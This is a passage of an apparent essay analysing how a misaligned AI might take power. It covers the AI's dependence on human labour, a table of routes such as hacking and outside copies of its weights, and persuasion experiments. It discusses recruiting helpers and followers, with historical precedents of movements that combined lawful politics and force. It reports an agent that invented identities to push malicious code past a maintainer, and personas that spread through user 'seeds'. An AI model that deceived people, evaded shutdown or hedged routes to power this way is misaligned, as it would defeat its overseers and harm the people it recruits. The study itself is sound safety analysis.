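Cotra and Lee disagree partly about why today's humanoid robots aren't very useful. Cotra suspects that the robots mainly lack good enough minds. If so, better AI could make bodies like today's far more useful, and factories already produce thousands or tens of thousands of them. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. Human hands have many touch sensors and can pick things up without crushing them. A human body can also work for decades, whereas a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't worth buying. Even after someone builds a prototype that can do what a person can, he expects it to take another ten to twenty years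 to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable copies. He cites small delivery robots that worked well six years ago and seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown, but the robots still aren't everywhere.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of the missing workers knew things such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra answers that companies will train AIs to do this work because it is profitable, and that more intelligent AIs could learn the rest by reading and experimenting. She also thinks superintelligent AIs might bypass ordinary robots by directing laboratory research that produces tiny, self-replicating,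 partly biological machines. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades.

AIs could take over without being completely self-sufficient, so Cotra also asks how many people they would still need. She guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions. She asks Lee about a future in which a thousand unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and do as the AI tells them. Lee thinks AIs could run a society in roughly this way a decade or more before robots can do everything, provided people put up with it, but that it would take far more than a thousand people. Robots might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody would have to be there to do the remaining 1%, and people would also be needed to work on telephone poles, in crawl spaces and in forests all over the world.

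An AI that needs tens of millions of workers can't kill everyone without eventually destroying itself, which is why Sable kept people alive for so long. To take control, it would have to keep people working by threatening, paying or persuading them, or by keeping them from realising who was in charge. Those workers could strike or sabotage the machines, so the AI would still need their cooperation after it had won. Cotra notes that once the AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a few coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough.

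Some forms of dependence are more urgent than others. An AI that lost its electricity supply would stop once batteries and generators ran out, but one that lost its supply of new chips could keep running on old ones until too many had failed, which might give it years to find another source. These dependencies would not restrain an AI that doesn't care whether it survives, or one of the desperate gamblers Sotala describes, but such an AI would not end up in control.

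### Which routes fail together?

| Route | What it yields | What it needs first | Traces | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money | Money, services, human labour | Computing power, someone to hold the assets | Contracts, accounts, employees | Loss of computing power or frozen accounts |
| Hacking | Money, information, computing power | Computing power, skills that beat current defences | Losses and records that victims can investigate | Loss of computing power or better defences |
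| Outside copies | Protection against the developer's shutdown | The weights, hardware, a way to keep it running | Data transfers, rental records, power use | Loss of hardware or of the means to pay for it |
| Leading AI research | Better successors, perhaps influence over their goals | The developer's trust and computing power | Code, experiment records, test results | Withdrawal by the developer |
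| Self-sufficient industry | Freedom from human labour | Robots, mines, chip plants, power stations and the knowledge to run them | Large physical sites and supply chains | A lasting shortage of energy or parts |

Every route in the table needs computing power, but not necessarily from the same source. Luna's shop depends on Anthropic, so if Anthropic withdrew the model, Luna could no longer run the shop, however much money was left in the account. The same decision would end any research the model was doing for Anthropic, but it would not stop a copy running on someone else's hardware. If the hardware company shut down that copy, the research at Anthropic could continue. An inside researcher and an outside copy are therefore good hedges for each other against losing computing power, unless finding one makes people shut down the other.

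Money and outside copies are more closely connected. A copy that rents its hardware has to earn at least what it costs to run, and more copies don't help if each one loses money. Luna took in about $4,000 a month and spent about the same on model fees, before rent and wages. A hundred copies with the same results would have no money left to rent hardware for another. If they could earn as much as GPT-6 Sol does in the simulation, at similar cost, each could pay for many more.

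Hacking could break this dependence, because a copy on stolen computing power can survive without an income. If defences improve, the AI can earn money instead of hacking. An event that stops one route, such as a court freezing the AI's accounts or a software update fixing a security flaw, wouldn't necessarily stop the other. Each route therefore protects against the other's failure, as long as the AI is good enough at both. But if it uses stolen money to start a business, an investigation of the theft may end both.

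All the efforts might also rely on the same judgement, and so share the same mistakes. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic put an AI manager called Seymour Cash above Claudius to stop it giving so much away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The two also sometimes chatted through the night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the business may have made money despite Cash, which had many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. A third agent, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise, was more successful. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear division between its work and Claudius's, so it can be useful to give copies of one model different jobs even if they are poor at catching each other's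 mistakes.

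## Can an AI win human helpers and devoted followers?

Nearly every economic and technical route to power depends on people at some point. Andon Labs had to sign the lease for Luna's shop, and Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems running. Human helpers could meet some of these needs for an AI. They could also be a hedge against a shutdown, because people outside the developer's control might still hold the AI's money or try to restore the AI.

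Helpers differ in what they know and what they want. Suppose a man rents a storage unit and fills it with computers for an AI. He may think his client is a small animation studio. He may know it is an AI and not mind, because it pays well. He may own a business and be housing the computers in return for advice that will ruin his competitors. Or he may believe the AI is a new kind of person and that he has to save it.

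The computers run equally well in all four cases, but the helpers react differently when the police question them. The man who thinks he works for animators has no reason to lie, though he also knows little. The paid helper wonders whether the money is worth the risk of prison. The businessman, who is an ally, tries to make a deal. The devoted follower may refuse to talk, though he may already have posted about his work online.

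### How well can AI persuade people?

An AI has to persuade each of these men of something, even if only that the animation studio exists. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, supported the research.

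In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. Each then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The researchers measured the effect against a control group that had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

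The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 contestants, 56 debaters, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours on research. The canvassers earned £140 an hour. The best persuaders in every group except the ordinary members of the public could win up to £1,000.

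| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters received eight hours of coaching from a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement could have been chance. The AI normally answered at once with almost 300 words per message, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Holding the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed made far more difference than the coaching, and the AI then did no better than the coached debaters.

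Hackenburg and colleagues therefore think the AI won by giving more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limit, and the number of claims strongly predicted how persuasive each group was. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, which would help an AI that wanted to deceive people. But an AI that could recruit only through short messages might lose most of its lead.

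In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity increased it by just under 7 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. People from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation. The researchers could no longer detect any effect of talking to the AI or to a canvasser on how much people gave.

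### From a small donation to a dangerous favour

The donors gave part of a £1 bonus to a respected charity once, but the man with the storage unit has to keep the computers running for months, lie to his landlord and perhaps risk prison. A single conversation whose effect mostly disappears within a year would not keep him doing that.

A recruit also hears from other people, whereas in the experiments each conversation had one persuader and nobody argued the other side. His wife may ask what is in the unit and why the electricity bill is so high. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that although AI persuades better than strangers do, it may not persuade better than people the audience already knows and trusts.

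The experiments could also understate the danger. An AI could talk to the same person every day, and the researchers don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. An AI seeking helpers also wouldn't need to persuade the average person. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, so an AI that won over one in a million of them would have hundreds of helpers.

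But finding those few is risky. Suppose that one person in a thousand would agree to a dangerous favour, and that one in a hundred of the others would report the request (both numbers are invented). To get ten helpers, the AI would have to ask about 10,000 people, and about 100 of them would report it. It could improve its chances by starting with harmless requests, or by asking only people already attached to it.

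### Helpers who do not know

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get help from strangers, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI was testing agents on a hacking exercise in a simulated network, and had given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous uses.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) describes how one agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, wrongly believed that a real piece of open-source software would help it solve the exercise. The agent proposed a change to the software that contained malicious code. The change needed approval from the maintainer, the person who decides which changes go in, so the agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept it.

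A student, Sinan Can Demir, got in the agent's way by posting a warning about the code. He had applied unsuccessfully for more than 20 internships and was looking for software projects to improve his CV, according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, which carries a Reuters interview with him. The agent replied that the code was harmless, then used a second account to agree with itself. Demir began to doubt his conclusion, so he ran the code in a safe environment, asked Claude to help him assess it, and found that he had been right. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

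In an interview carried by NDTV, Demir says he thought the agent was human because it lied. He hadn't known that an AI could lie to real developers.

The agent only needed the maintainer to approve one change, and he need never have learned what he had done. It failed partly because Demir could check what it said. Someone who hears 37 claims about a policy can't test them all mid-conversation, but anyone with the right skills can run a program and see what it does. An AI would have a better chance with a lie that is harder to test. The defence also depended on a student who had spare time. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance.

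Experts disagree about what the case shows. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," says Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She is more concerned about people who give capable agents the tools and access to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems. He worries that agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes when these look useful. He says the companies still can't prevent this, despite enormous financial incentives to do so.

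Mitchell is right that the case reveals little about what the agent wanted beyond finishing its exercise. AISI isn't yet certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. It found unsanctioned actions in only 10 of 122 runs, and most of them belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. But Hobbhahn's worry remains, because an AI that will deceive a maintainer to finish an exercise might do the same for an aim of its own. After Demir's challenge, the agent considered trying again under a new identity.

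### Paid helpers

The staff of Luna's shop in San Francisco knowingly take instructions from an AI. But Andon Labs formally employs them, so a human company owes them their wages and would be responsible for an illegal order. People will evidently accept an AI as a manager when the job is lawful and the pay is secure, but they might not work for an AI with no company behind it.

A misaligned AI would have trouble making deals with human helpers. If it failed to pay, the worker would have nobody to sue, so he would sensibly ask for the money first. But if he then did nothing, the AI could not take him to court. Human criminals have the same problem and often solve it with threats, family ties or reputation. An AI could build a reputation by paying promptly for many small jobs. But its workers would have to know that the same client was behind all of them, and an investigator who found one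 job could use that connection to look for the rest.

### Allies, and the example of Cortés

An ally has his own aim that the AI can serve, such as winning a war or an election, and he may already be powerful. The main argument that a small newcomer can gain power through allies comes from history. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, points to three European conquerors of the early sixteenth century. He was answering people who thought nobody could take over the world without more power than everyone else combined.

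Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred Spaniards, and the Aztec capital fell within about two years. Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca empire with even fewer. Portugal's Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by Kokotajlo's account he had seized the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade by 1513. All three used local forces. Kokotajlo says 98% of Cortés's army was native, and notes that Cortés sent native soldiers against neighbouring states as soon as he had beaten the Aztecs.

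Cortés also shows how allies can make a second attempt possible. He didn't hedge when he invaded, and he sank his own ships so that his men couldn't leave. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of their capital and killed many of his men. Tlaxcala, a state that had long been at war with the Aztecs, took in the survivors, and the following year he came back and won. Without the Tlaxcalans he probably couldn't have tried again.

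Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and had not studied the cases in detail. He found them suggestive but said they prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read some history books and his overall opinion had not changed.

Historians have reason to be more careful, because much of the evidence comes from the conquerors. Gardiner writes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish authors presented an exploitative project as a just war and portrayed the native people as childlike to excuse their own brutality. They also had reason to make Spanish cunning look decisive. Many historians now treat the fall of the Aztecs as largely a war among the peoples of Mexico, with the Spaniards as one party. On that reading, the Tlaxcalans used Cortés as much as he used them, and the precedent looks more like a large coalition in which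 a tiny group ends up with most of the power than a tiny group conquering an empire. That could still worry people who expect an AI to take sides in existing human quarrels.

Disease is another difficulty, because smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population. Kokotajlo replies that Afonso succeeded without an epidemic, and that disease did not let Europeans take over Africa or Asia. But Afonso's conquest, the only one of the three without an epidemic, was also the smallest, since he captured ports and did not overthrow a great inland empire.

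Kokotajlo's examples are also all successes. An estimate of a small expedition's chances would have to include failures such as that of Pánfilo de Narváez, who landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men. Four of them reached Mexico eight years later.

When the Tlaxcalans allied with Cortés, they could not have known how the Spaniards would treat allies they no longer needed. A politician considering an alliance with an AI can learn from that history, but he might still accept if he thought his rival was about to do so.

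### Devoted followers

In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Many people in online communities for chatbot users mourned it as a friend or lover, according to Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Users campaigned for its return, and OpenAI restored it within days. *the alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an opinion post written with AI assistance, calls the campaigners the Keep4o movement. It also claims that users sent death threats to OpenAI employees in the model's own words. That would be a crime committed on behalf of an AI, but such a serious charge needs better evidence.

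Lopez credits GPT-4o with inspiring the campaign and wonders whether its success was luck. But customers can win a product's return without an AI encouraging them. In 1985, Coca-Cola brought back its old recipe after less than three months of complaints.

Unlike a drink, GPT-4o talked to its users every day. Lopez examined what some of these conversations led to by reading hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand. She found a pattern that took off in April 2025, mostly among GPT-4o users. A user would announce that his chatbot had "awakened" as a persona, a character with its own personality and interests. He would start posting on its behalf, and soon the persona was writing nearly all his posts. Many personas shared a mystical creed about spirals and consciousness, so Lopez named them Spiral Personas.

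The user and the persona would then start a project. Some published "seeds", short prompts intended to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked. Others saved "spores", collections of text that described a persona well enough to revive it later. They founded forums, campaigned for AI rights and wrote manifestos, often explicitly so that future models would learn from them. A few wrote plans for replacing present civilisation, which Lopez found very silly.

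Lopez calls these personas "parasitic" because she thinks most of them harm their users, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. A parasite doesn't need intentions, and she thinks the personas most likely spread largely without a deliberate plan. But she also considers the possibility that they are a rogue AI's first clumsy steps towards a takeover.

A reader who writes as nostalgebraist objected to the comparison, arguing that some users may sincerely believe they are helping conscious beings in trouble, in which case their behaviour is misguided altruism. He likened the comparison to an account of Christianity that describes how Christians spread the Bible but not what they believe. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity played a part, but thought many users were also acting on an inflated sense of their own importance, which the AI had encouraged. She added that an ant with a fungus in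 its brain might feel happy too, so she did not think a user's consent settles the matter.

Lopez's evidence is a collection of cases with no comparison group. She lists heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but we can't tell how much they matter without knowing how common they are among other people who post about ChatGPT. Her cases don't give a reliable rate either. She puts ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million, so a thousand affected accounts would be one in 190,000, but she could find only people who posted in public, and some of them may have been playing a game.

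The devotion was also fragile. Some users broke away when their persona told a lie too obvious to ignore. Many more went back to their old interests in August 2025, which Lopez attributes mainly to OpenAI withdrawing the model.

### Who was looking for whom?

People's attachment to an AI doesn't show that it sought followers, since people also grow attached to cars, ships and dead singers. Showing that it did would require evidence that it acted to win followers in ways neither its users nor its operators had asked for.

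The persuasion experiments show that models can persuade people, but they don't meet this test because the researchers instructed the models to do so. The campaign for GPT-4o shows that people became attached to it, and that such attachment could protect a model from withdrawal whether or not the model encouraged it.

Spiral Personas are harder to classify. According to Lopez, the personas led the projects, and most of the users would not have started them alone. But a chatbot tends to continue whatever story its user has begun, and in the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started with a seed. Reddit readers also see a biased sample. Suppose a million conversations drift in different directions, and in a thousand of them the persona happens to suggest posting online. Strangers read only about those thousand, and the seeds in the posts then produce more personas of the same kind.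 The personas could spread this way even if no AI had any lasting wish for followers.

*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's post, examines what the comparison with parasites predicts. One plausible prediction is that the most widespread personas will ask little of their users. A persona can continue for months if it only gets its user to post a poem, but it loses the user if it gets them arrested. If so, this process would not by itself produce followers who take serious risks.

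The maintainer case is the clearest evidence of an AI seeking people out. The agent picked strangers, approached them and changed its story when one objected. But it was trying to get their unwitting help with a single job, which didn't require followers. None of these cases shows an AI deliberately building a following to gain power.

### What helpers would cost the AI

Devoted followers may be the least likely to betray an AI, but they are bad at keeping quiet. Lopez found so many because they constantly posted about their personas. Members of human conspiracies also leak secrets, but most try not to.

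Paid helpers and allies can change sides. A man who houses computers for the AI for money may take a better offer from a government, which can also give him immunity from prosecution. An ally stays only while the AI looks like the best way to get what he wants. If he hears that the authorities have found one of the AI's other efforts, he may talk to them before somebody else does.

Followers can also quarrel when they meet if an AI has told each of them that they are uniquely important. Lopez mentions users who were upset to find other people publishing insights they had thought were their own, and who suspected theft.

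Followers' aims may also differ from the AI's. In the communities that Lopez studied, users complained that GPT-5 was less "emergent" than GPT-4o. An AI that made itself more capable might therefore lose the followers who loved the earlier version. Followers who saved a spore might not preserve much of the AI either, because a spore describes a character. Anyone who uses it on another company's model revives the persona's manner without the original weights, and possibly without the original goals. But devotion can lead people to do more than post, as when members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed for their leader.

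An AI could limit the damage by telling each helper very little. The man who believes in the animation studio doesn't know the plan, so he can't reveal it. He can't continue it either, and if the developer shuts down the AI and the rent money stops, he will clear out the unit. To carry on without the AI, a helper would need to know roughly what it was trying to achieve, and he could then tell the police.

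## How have human movements fared when they combined lawful politics with force or subversion?

Like an AI with human helpers, a movement that breaks the law has to worry about who might betray it. Many movements deal with this by splitting into a lawful party that contests elections and an armed or secret wing that hides what it does, sometimes even from party members. This strategy is the closest human counterpart to an AI that pursues several routes to power at once.

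The Nazi party, the Irish republicans of Sinn Féin and the IRA, Hugo Chávez's group of officers in Venezuela and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo all tried both elections and force. Hitler and Chávez ended up ruling their countries, while the police broke up Aum. The Irish republicans came to share power in Northern Ireland, which they had wanted to take out of the United Kingdom.

### What a party and an armed wing do for each other

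A party can openly rent offices, collect donations and ask strangers to join. Its leaders learn from election results how many supporters they have and where those supporters live. Members who win seats get salaries and sometimes legal protection. Members of the German parliament in the 1920s had immunity from prosecution and travelled free on the railways, which suited a party that wanted to send speakers all over the country. And if the armed wing ever wants to negotiate, the party has people a minister can meet without much embarrassment.

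An armed wing can guard a party's meetings and frighten its rivals. It also gives the government a reason to talk to a party it could otherwise ignore.

But the political and armed wings also harm each other. Bombs that kill bystanders lose the party votes, often among the people it most needs to win over. When the party compromises, the fighters suspect its leaders of selling them out. An open party is also easier to infiltrate than a secret cell. Denis Donaldson, who ran Sinn Féin's office at the Northern Ireland Assembly, admitted in 2005 that he had spied for the British for about twenty years.

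Combining lawful politics with force also protects a movement better against losing an election than against a failed uprising. An armed wing can carry on after the party loses an election because it never depended on winning. After a failed uprising, however, the government can immediately ban the party, which may not survive.

Some armed groups therefore take part in elections only indirectly. In *New working paper with Matanock*, the political scientist Staniland (2017) identifies four strategies, based on whether a group runs its own candidates and whether it takes a public position on the election. A group that does both has an armed political party, while a group that does neither may still secretly back someone else's candidate. *How and Why Armed Groups Participate in Elections*, by Staniland and Aila Matanock, argues that the choice depends on how powerful the group is, how much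 popular support it expects, and whether the state tolerates or represses it.

### The Nazi party after the failed putsch

On 8 November 1923, Adolf Hitler and his allies, with about 2,000 men, tried to seize Munich as a base for a march against the national government. The police stopped them with gunfire the next day, and fifteen rebels and four policemen died. Bavaria banned the Nazi Party, which had never stood in a national election.

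Hitler could have expected a long prison sentence or deportation. He was an Austrian citizen, and German law required courts to deport foreigners convicted of treason. He had also served a month in prison in 1922 for breaking up a rival's meeting. But the presiding judge, Georg Neithardt, sympathised with the far right. He let Hitler make long speeches, which newspapers reported all over Germany, and declined to deport him. The court sentenced Hitler to five years, with a chance of parole after six months, and he was free before Christmas 1924.

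Bavaria lifted its ban on the Nazi Party in February 1925, and Hitler refounded the party the same month. According to Kurt Lüdecke, a follower who visited him in prison, Hitler had already concluded that outvoting his opponents would take longer than shooting them, but that the constitution would then guarantee the result. Lüdecke published this more than ten years later, so the wording is doubtful, but the account matches what the party did.

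| National election | Nazi share of the vote | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| May 1924 (in an alliance, with Hitler in prison) | 6.5% | 32 |
| December 1924 (in an alliance) | 3.0% | 14 |
| May 1928 | 2.6% | 12 |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | 107 |
| July 1932 | 37.3% | 230 |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | 196 |
| March 1933 (with Hitler as chancellor) | 43.9% | 288 |

In 1928, three years after its refounding, the Nazi Party had gained almost nothing from its lawful strategy. Then the Depression hit, and by early 1932 more than six million Germans were out of work. The Nazis hadn't caused the crisis, but they were able to benefit from it, partly because they had spent the lean years setting up local branches and training speakers.

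The Nazis also never gave up force. The SA, the party's brown-shirted paramilitary wing, grew to hundreds of thousands of men, who guarded party meetings and fought Communists in the streets. Hitler meanwhile testified in court in September 1930 that he would take power only by legal means. Many SA men disliked this policy and also wanted better pay and more places on the party's list of candidates. SA men in Berlin stormed the party's offices in August 1930, and some rebelled again the following spring.

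In November 1931 a defector gave the police plans for emergency rule that Nazi officials in the state of Hesse had drafted. The plans included the death penalty for people who resisted. Hitler denied knowing about them, and the treason case ended without a conviction. The authorities could have used the evidence to ruin the lawful party, but didn't. A few months later the government banned the SA. The next chancellor, Franz von Papen, lifted the ban within about two months because he wanted Hitler's support.

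Hitler never won a majority in a free election. By the end of 1932 his party was losing votes and short of money. He became chancellor on 30 January 1933 because Papen and other conservatives around President Hindenburg thought they could use his popularity and control him. Once in office, he combined legal power with force. Men from the SA, the Nazi paramilitary force, served as auxiliary police during the campaign for the March 1933 election, and stood around the chamber when parliament voted to let Hitler make laws without it. In the summer of 1934 he had the SA's leaders killed.

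### Sinn Féin and the IRA

Irish republicans had mostly boycotted elections until 1981, when they turned to them almost by accident. In March of that year, the member of parliament for Fermanagh and South Tyrone, in Northern Ireland, died. Bobby Sands, a prisoner from the IRA, which was fighting to end British rule there, had just begun a hunger strike. His supporters entered him as a candidate, and he won on 9 April with 51.2% of the vote. He died of hunger less than a month later.

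Parliament quickly passed a law to stop prisoners like Sands from standing. Owen Carron, Sands's election agent, stood in his place and won in August with about 800 more votes than Sands had received. That autumn Danny Morrison, a leading republican, asked the conference of Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, whether anyone would object to taking power with a ballot paper in one hand and an Armalite rifle in the other. Sinn Féin began to contest elections regularly, while the IRA continued to kill people.

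| Election in Northern Ireland | Sinn Féin's share of the vote | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly, 1982 | 10.1% | 5 |
| UK parliament, 1983 | 13.4% | 1 |
| UK parliament, 1987 | 11.4% | 1 |
| UK parliament, 1992 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Peace forum, 1996 | 15.5% | 17 |
| UK parliament, 1997 | 16.1% | 2 |
| Assembly, 1998 | 17.6% | 18 |

After 1983 Sinn Féin's vote stopped growing. Most Catholic voters preferred the SDLP, a nationalist party that rejected violence. In November 1987 an IRA bomb in Enniskillen, in the constituency that had elected Sands, killed eleven people who had gathered to remember the war dead. At the next local elections Sinn Féin lost four of its eight seats on the Fermanagh council. Gerry Adams, the party's president, publicly told the IRA to be more careful. From 1988 to 1994 the British government also barred broadcasters from airing the voices of Sinn Féin's representatives,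 so actors read out their words.

The IRA's armed campaign still helped Sinn Féin. Ministers wanted to deal with the party largely because its leaders might be able to get the IRA to stop. The IRA declared a ceasefire in August 1994, broke it in February 1996 with a bomb that killed two people in London, and restored it in July 1997. Negotiators reached the Good Friday Agreement on 10 April 1998.

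Sinn Féin's best results came in these last years, but its share of the vote was already much higher in May 1996, less than four months after the London bomb, so voters may not simply have been rewarding the movement for giving up force. They may have voted for the party to encourage it to make peace, or because the SDLP's leader had made it more respectable by talking to Adams. The figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

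Under the agreement, more than 400 prisoners from armed groups on both sides went free early, and Sinn Féin got a share in government. Northern Ireland stayed in the United Kingdom and will remain there unless a majority there votes to leave. In 2022, seventeen years after the IRA announced the end of its armed campaign, Sinn Féin became the largest party in the Assembly. By then Sinn Féin had gained a good deal of power but had not achieved the united Ireland the IRA had fought for.

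### Chávez after the failed coup

Hugo Chávez and a few other young officers formed a secret group inside the Venezuelan army in the early 1980s. On 4 February 1992 they tried to overthrow President Carlos Andrés Pérez. Other rebels took Maracaibo, the country's second-largest city, but Chávez failed to capture the president in Caracas and surrendered. The official death toll was 32.

The government wanted the remaining rebels to lay down their arms, so it let Chávez speak to them live on television. He took responsibility for the defeat and said that the rebels had failed "for now". The speech lasted little more than a minute and made Chávez, then an unknown lieutenant colonel, famous. Other officers made a second attempt in November, while he was in prison, but it also failed, and 172 people died.

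In December 1993 Rafael Caldera, a former president who had expressed some understanding of the rebels' grievances in the Senate, won the presidency with 30.5% of the vote. He dropped the charges against Chávez and released him in March 1994. Because no court had convicted him, Chávez could still run for office. At first he urged his supporters to boycott elections, but in 1997 he changed his mind and founded a party.

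At the end of that year, polls put Irene Sáez, a former Miss Universe, far ahead of Chávez. But the price of oil, on which the country's income depended, was collapsing, and voters were tired of the two parties that had governed for forty years. Shortly before the election, those parties dropped their candidates to try to stop him. Chávez won in December 1998 with 56.2% of the vote.

After his 1992 coup failed, Chávez tried again through elections. At the time of the coup he had a secret group but no lawful party, so he had no voters to lose over it, and the party he founded later had no armed wing to embarrass it. The coup made him famous, which he could use in an election. It also made Francisco Arias, who had led the rebels in Maracaibo, famous enough to become a rival, and Arias ran against him for president in 2000.

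### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara started a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984, and it grew into Aum Shinrikyo. In 1989 it was legally recognized as a religious corporation, which lowered its taxes and made officials reluctant to interfere. Aum ran computer shops and restaurants, and members who came to live with the group handed over their savings. By 1995 it had around 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia.

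Asahara and 24 of his followers stood for parliament in February 1990, and all of them lost. Asahara received 1,783 votes in a Tokyo district where roughly half a million people voted. He claimed that the authorities had rigged the count.

Aum was already pursuing both electoral politics and violence before this humiliation. Three months before the election, members murdered a lawyer who was helping the families of recruits, along with his wife and baby son. After the defeat, Aum gave up on elections and put more effort into weapons.

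Aum's attacks also went badly. It had money, trained scientists and followers who would do whatever Asahara told them, but most of its early attempts to cause mass deaths harmed nobody. The police didn't stop it during these years. When Aum killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, investigators suspected a local man who had reported the poisoning and whose wife was among the victims.

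On 20 March 1995 members of Aum released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, partly to disrupt a police investigation. The attack killed fourteen people and sickened or injured at least a thousand. Two days later about 2,500 police officers raided Aum's buildings, and in May they found Asahara. In October a court dissolved the religious corporation, which then went bankrupt. Courts sentenced thirteen members to death, and Japan executed them in 2018. The authorities still monitor small successor groups.

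Aum nominally had the most routes of the four movements, with a party, businesses, legal privileges, foreign branches and a secret weapons programme. But it had one leader, and the same people and buildings served several purposes, so one set of raids reached nearly all of it. An optimist about AI could cite this, but a pessimist could reply that Aum had been killing people for six years by then, and that it had survived repeated failures because nobody had connected them.

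### How often do armed groups turn to elections?

Four famous cases can't show how often a strategy works. That requires a list of armed groups compiled without regard to how each one ended.

Matanock, in *Using violence, seeking votes*, presents such a list. It covers 752 groups that used violence for political aims, and records whether each ran candidates in national legislative elections between 1970 and 2010. Only 102 of them, or 14%, ever did. She divides the cases into three kinds:

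| Kind of participation | Groups or cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| While still fighting | 21 groups | Sinn Féin and the IRA |
| After a peace agreement | 53 groups | The Maoists in Nepal |
| After winning the war | 31 cases | The Sandinistas in Nicaragua |

The first row shows the two-track strategy in the strict sense, which is fighting and taking part in elections at the same time. Fewer than 3% of the groups tried it. The Sandinistas and other victors already had power, so elections weren't a second route to it.

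These figures are underestimates. Matanock counts only candidates who are eligible under the electoral rules and stand for the group's own party or one openly allied with it. She leaves out independents, local elections and secret support for politicians. She also excludes coups from the cases she takes from the main database of armed conflicts, so her data probably omit Chávez's officers.

A looser definition gives a much higher number. In *Political Parties and Terrorist Groups*, Leonard Weinberg, Ami Pedahzur and Arie Perliger examined 430 terrorist groups active between 1900 and 2004 and found that 203 had ties to a political party. The party usually came first. In 134 cases it supported the terrorist group, created it or turned into it, while 48 terrorist groups founded a party or became one. In another 11 cases, a party turned to terrorism and later returned to party politics.

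None of these numbers measure whether the groups got what they wanted. The research organisation RAND came closer to measuring this in a study of 648 terrorist groups that existed between 1968 and 2006. It examined why 268 of them had ended, leaving out those whose members carried on in other groups.

| Main reason the group ended | Share of the 268 groups |
|---|---|
| Moved to nonviolent politics | 43% |
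| Police arrested or killed key members | 40% |
| Achieved its aims | 10% |
| Military force | 7% |

Moving into politics isn't the same as succeeding at it, so the 43% is less encouraging for anyone planning a second route than it looks. RAND's examples include a French group that carried out a few attacks in protest at the 1991 Gulf War and then stopped. About 27 groups, or 4% of all 648, achieved their aims, and some of those did not cause the outcome they wanted. Several Armenian groups, for example, wanted an independent Armenia, which came about through the collapse of the Soviet Union, and they had done nothing to cause that collapse.

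RAND also found that groups with narrow aims, such as changing a policy or a border, were more likely to end through politics than groups that wanted to remake society. A government can offer something to people who want a different border, but Japan's government had very little to offer Asahara.

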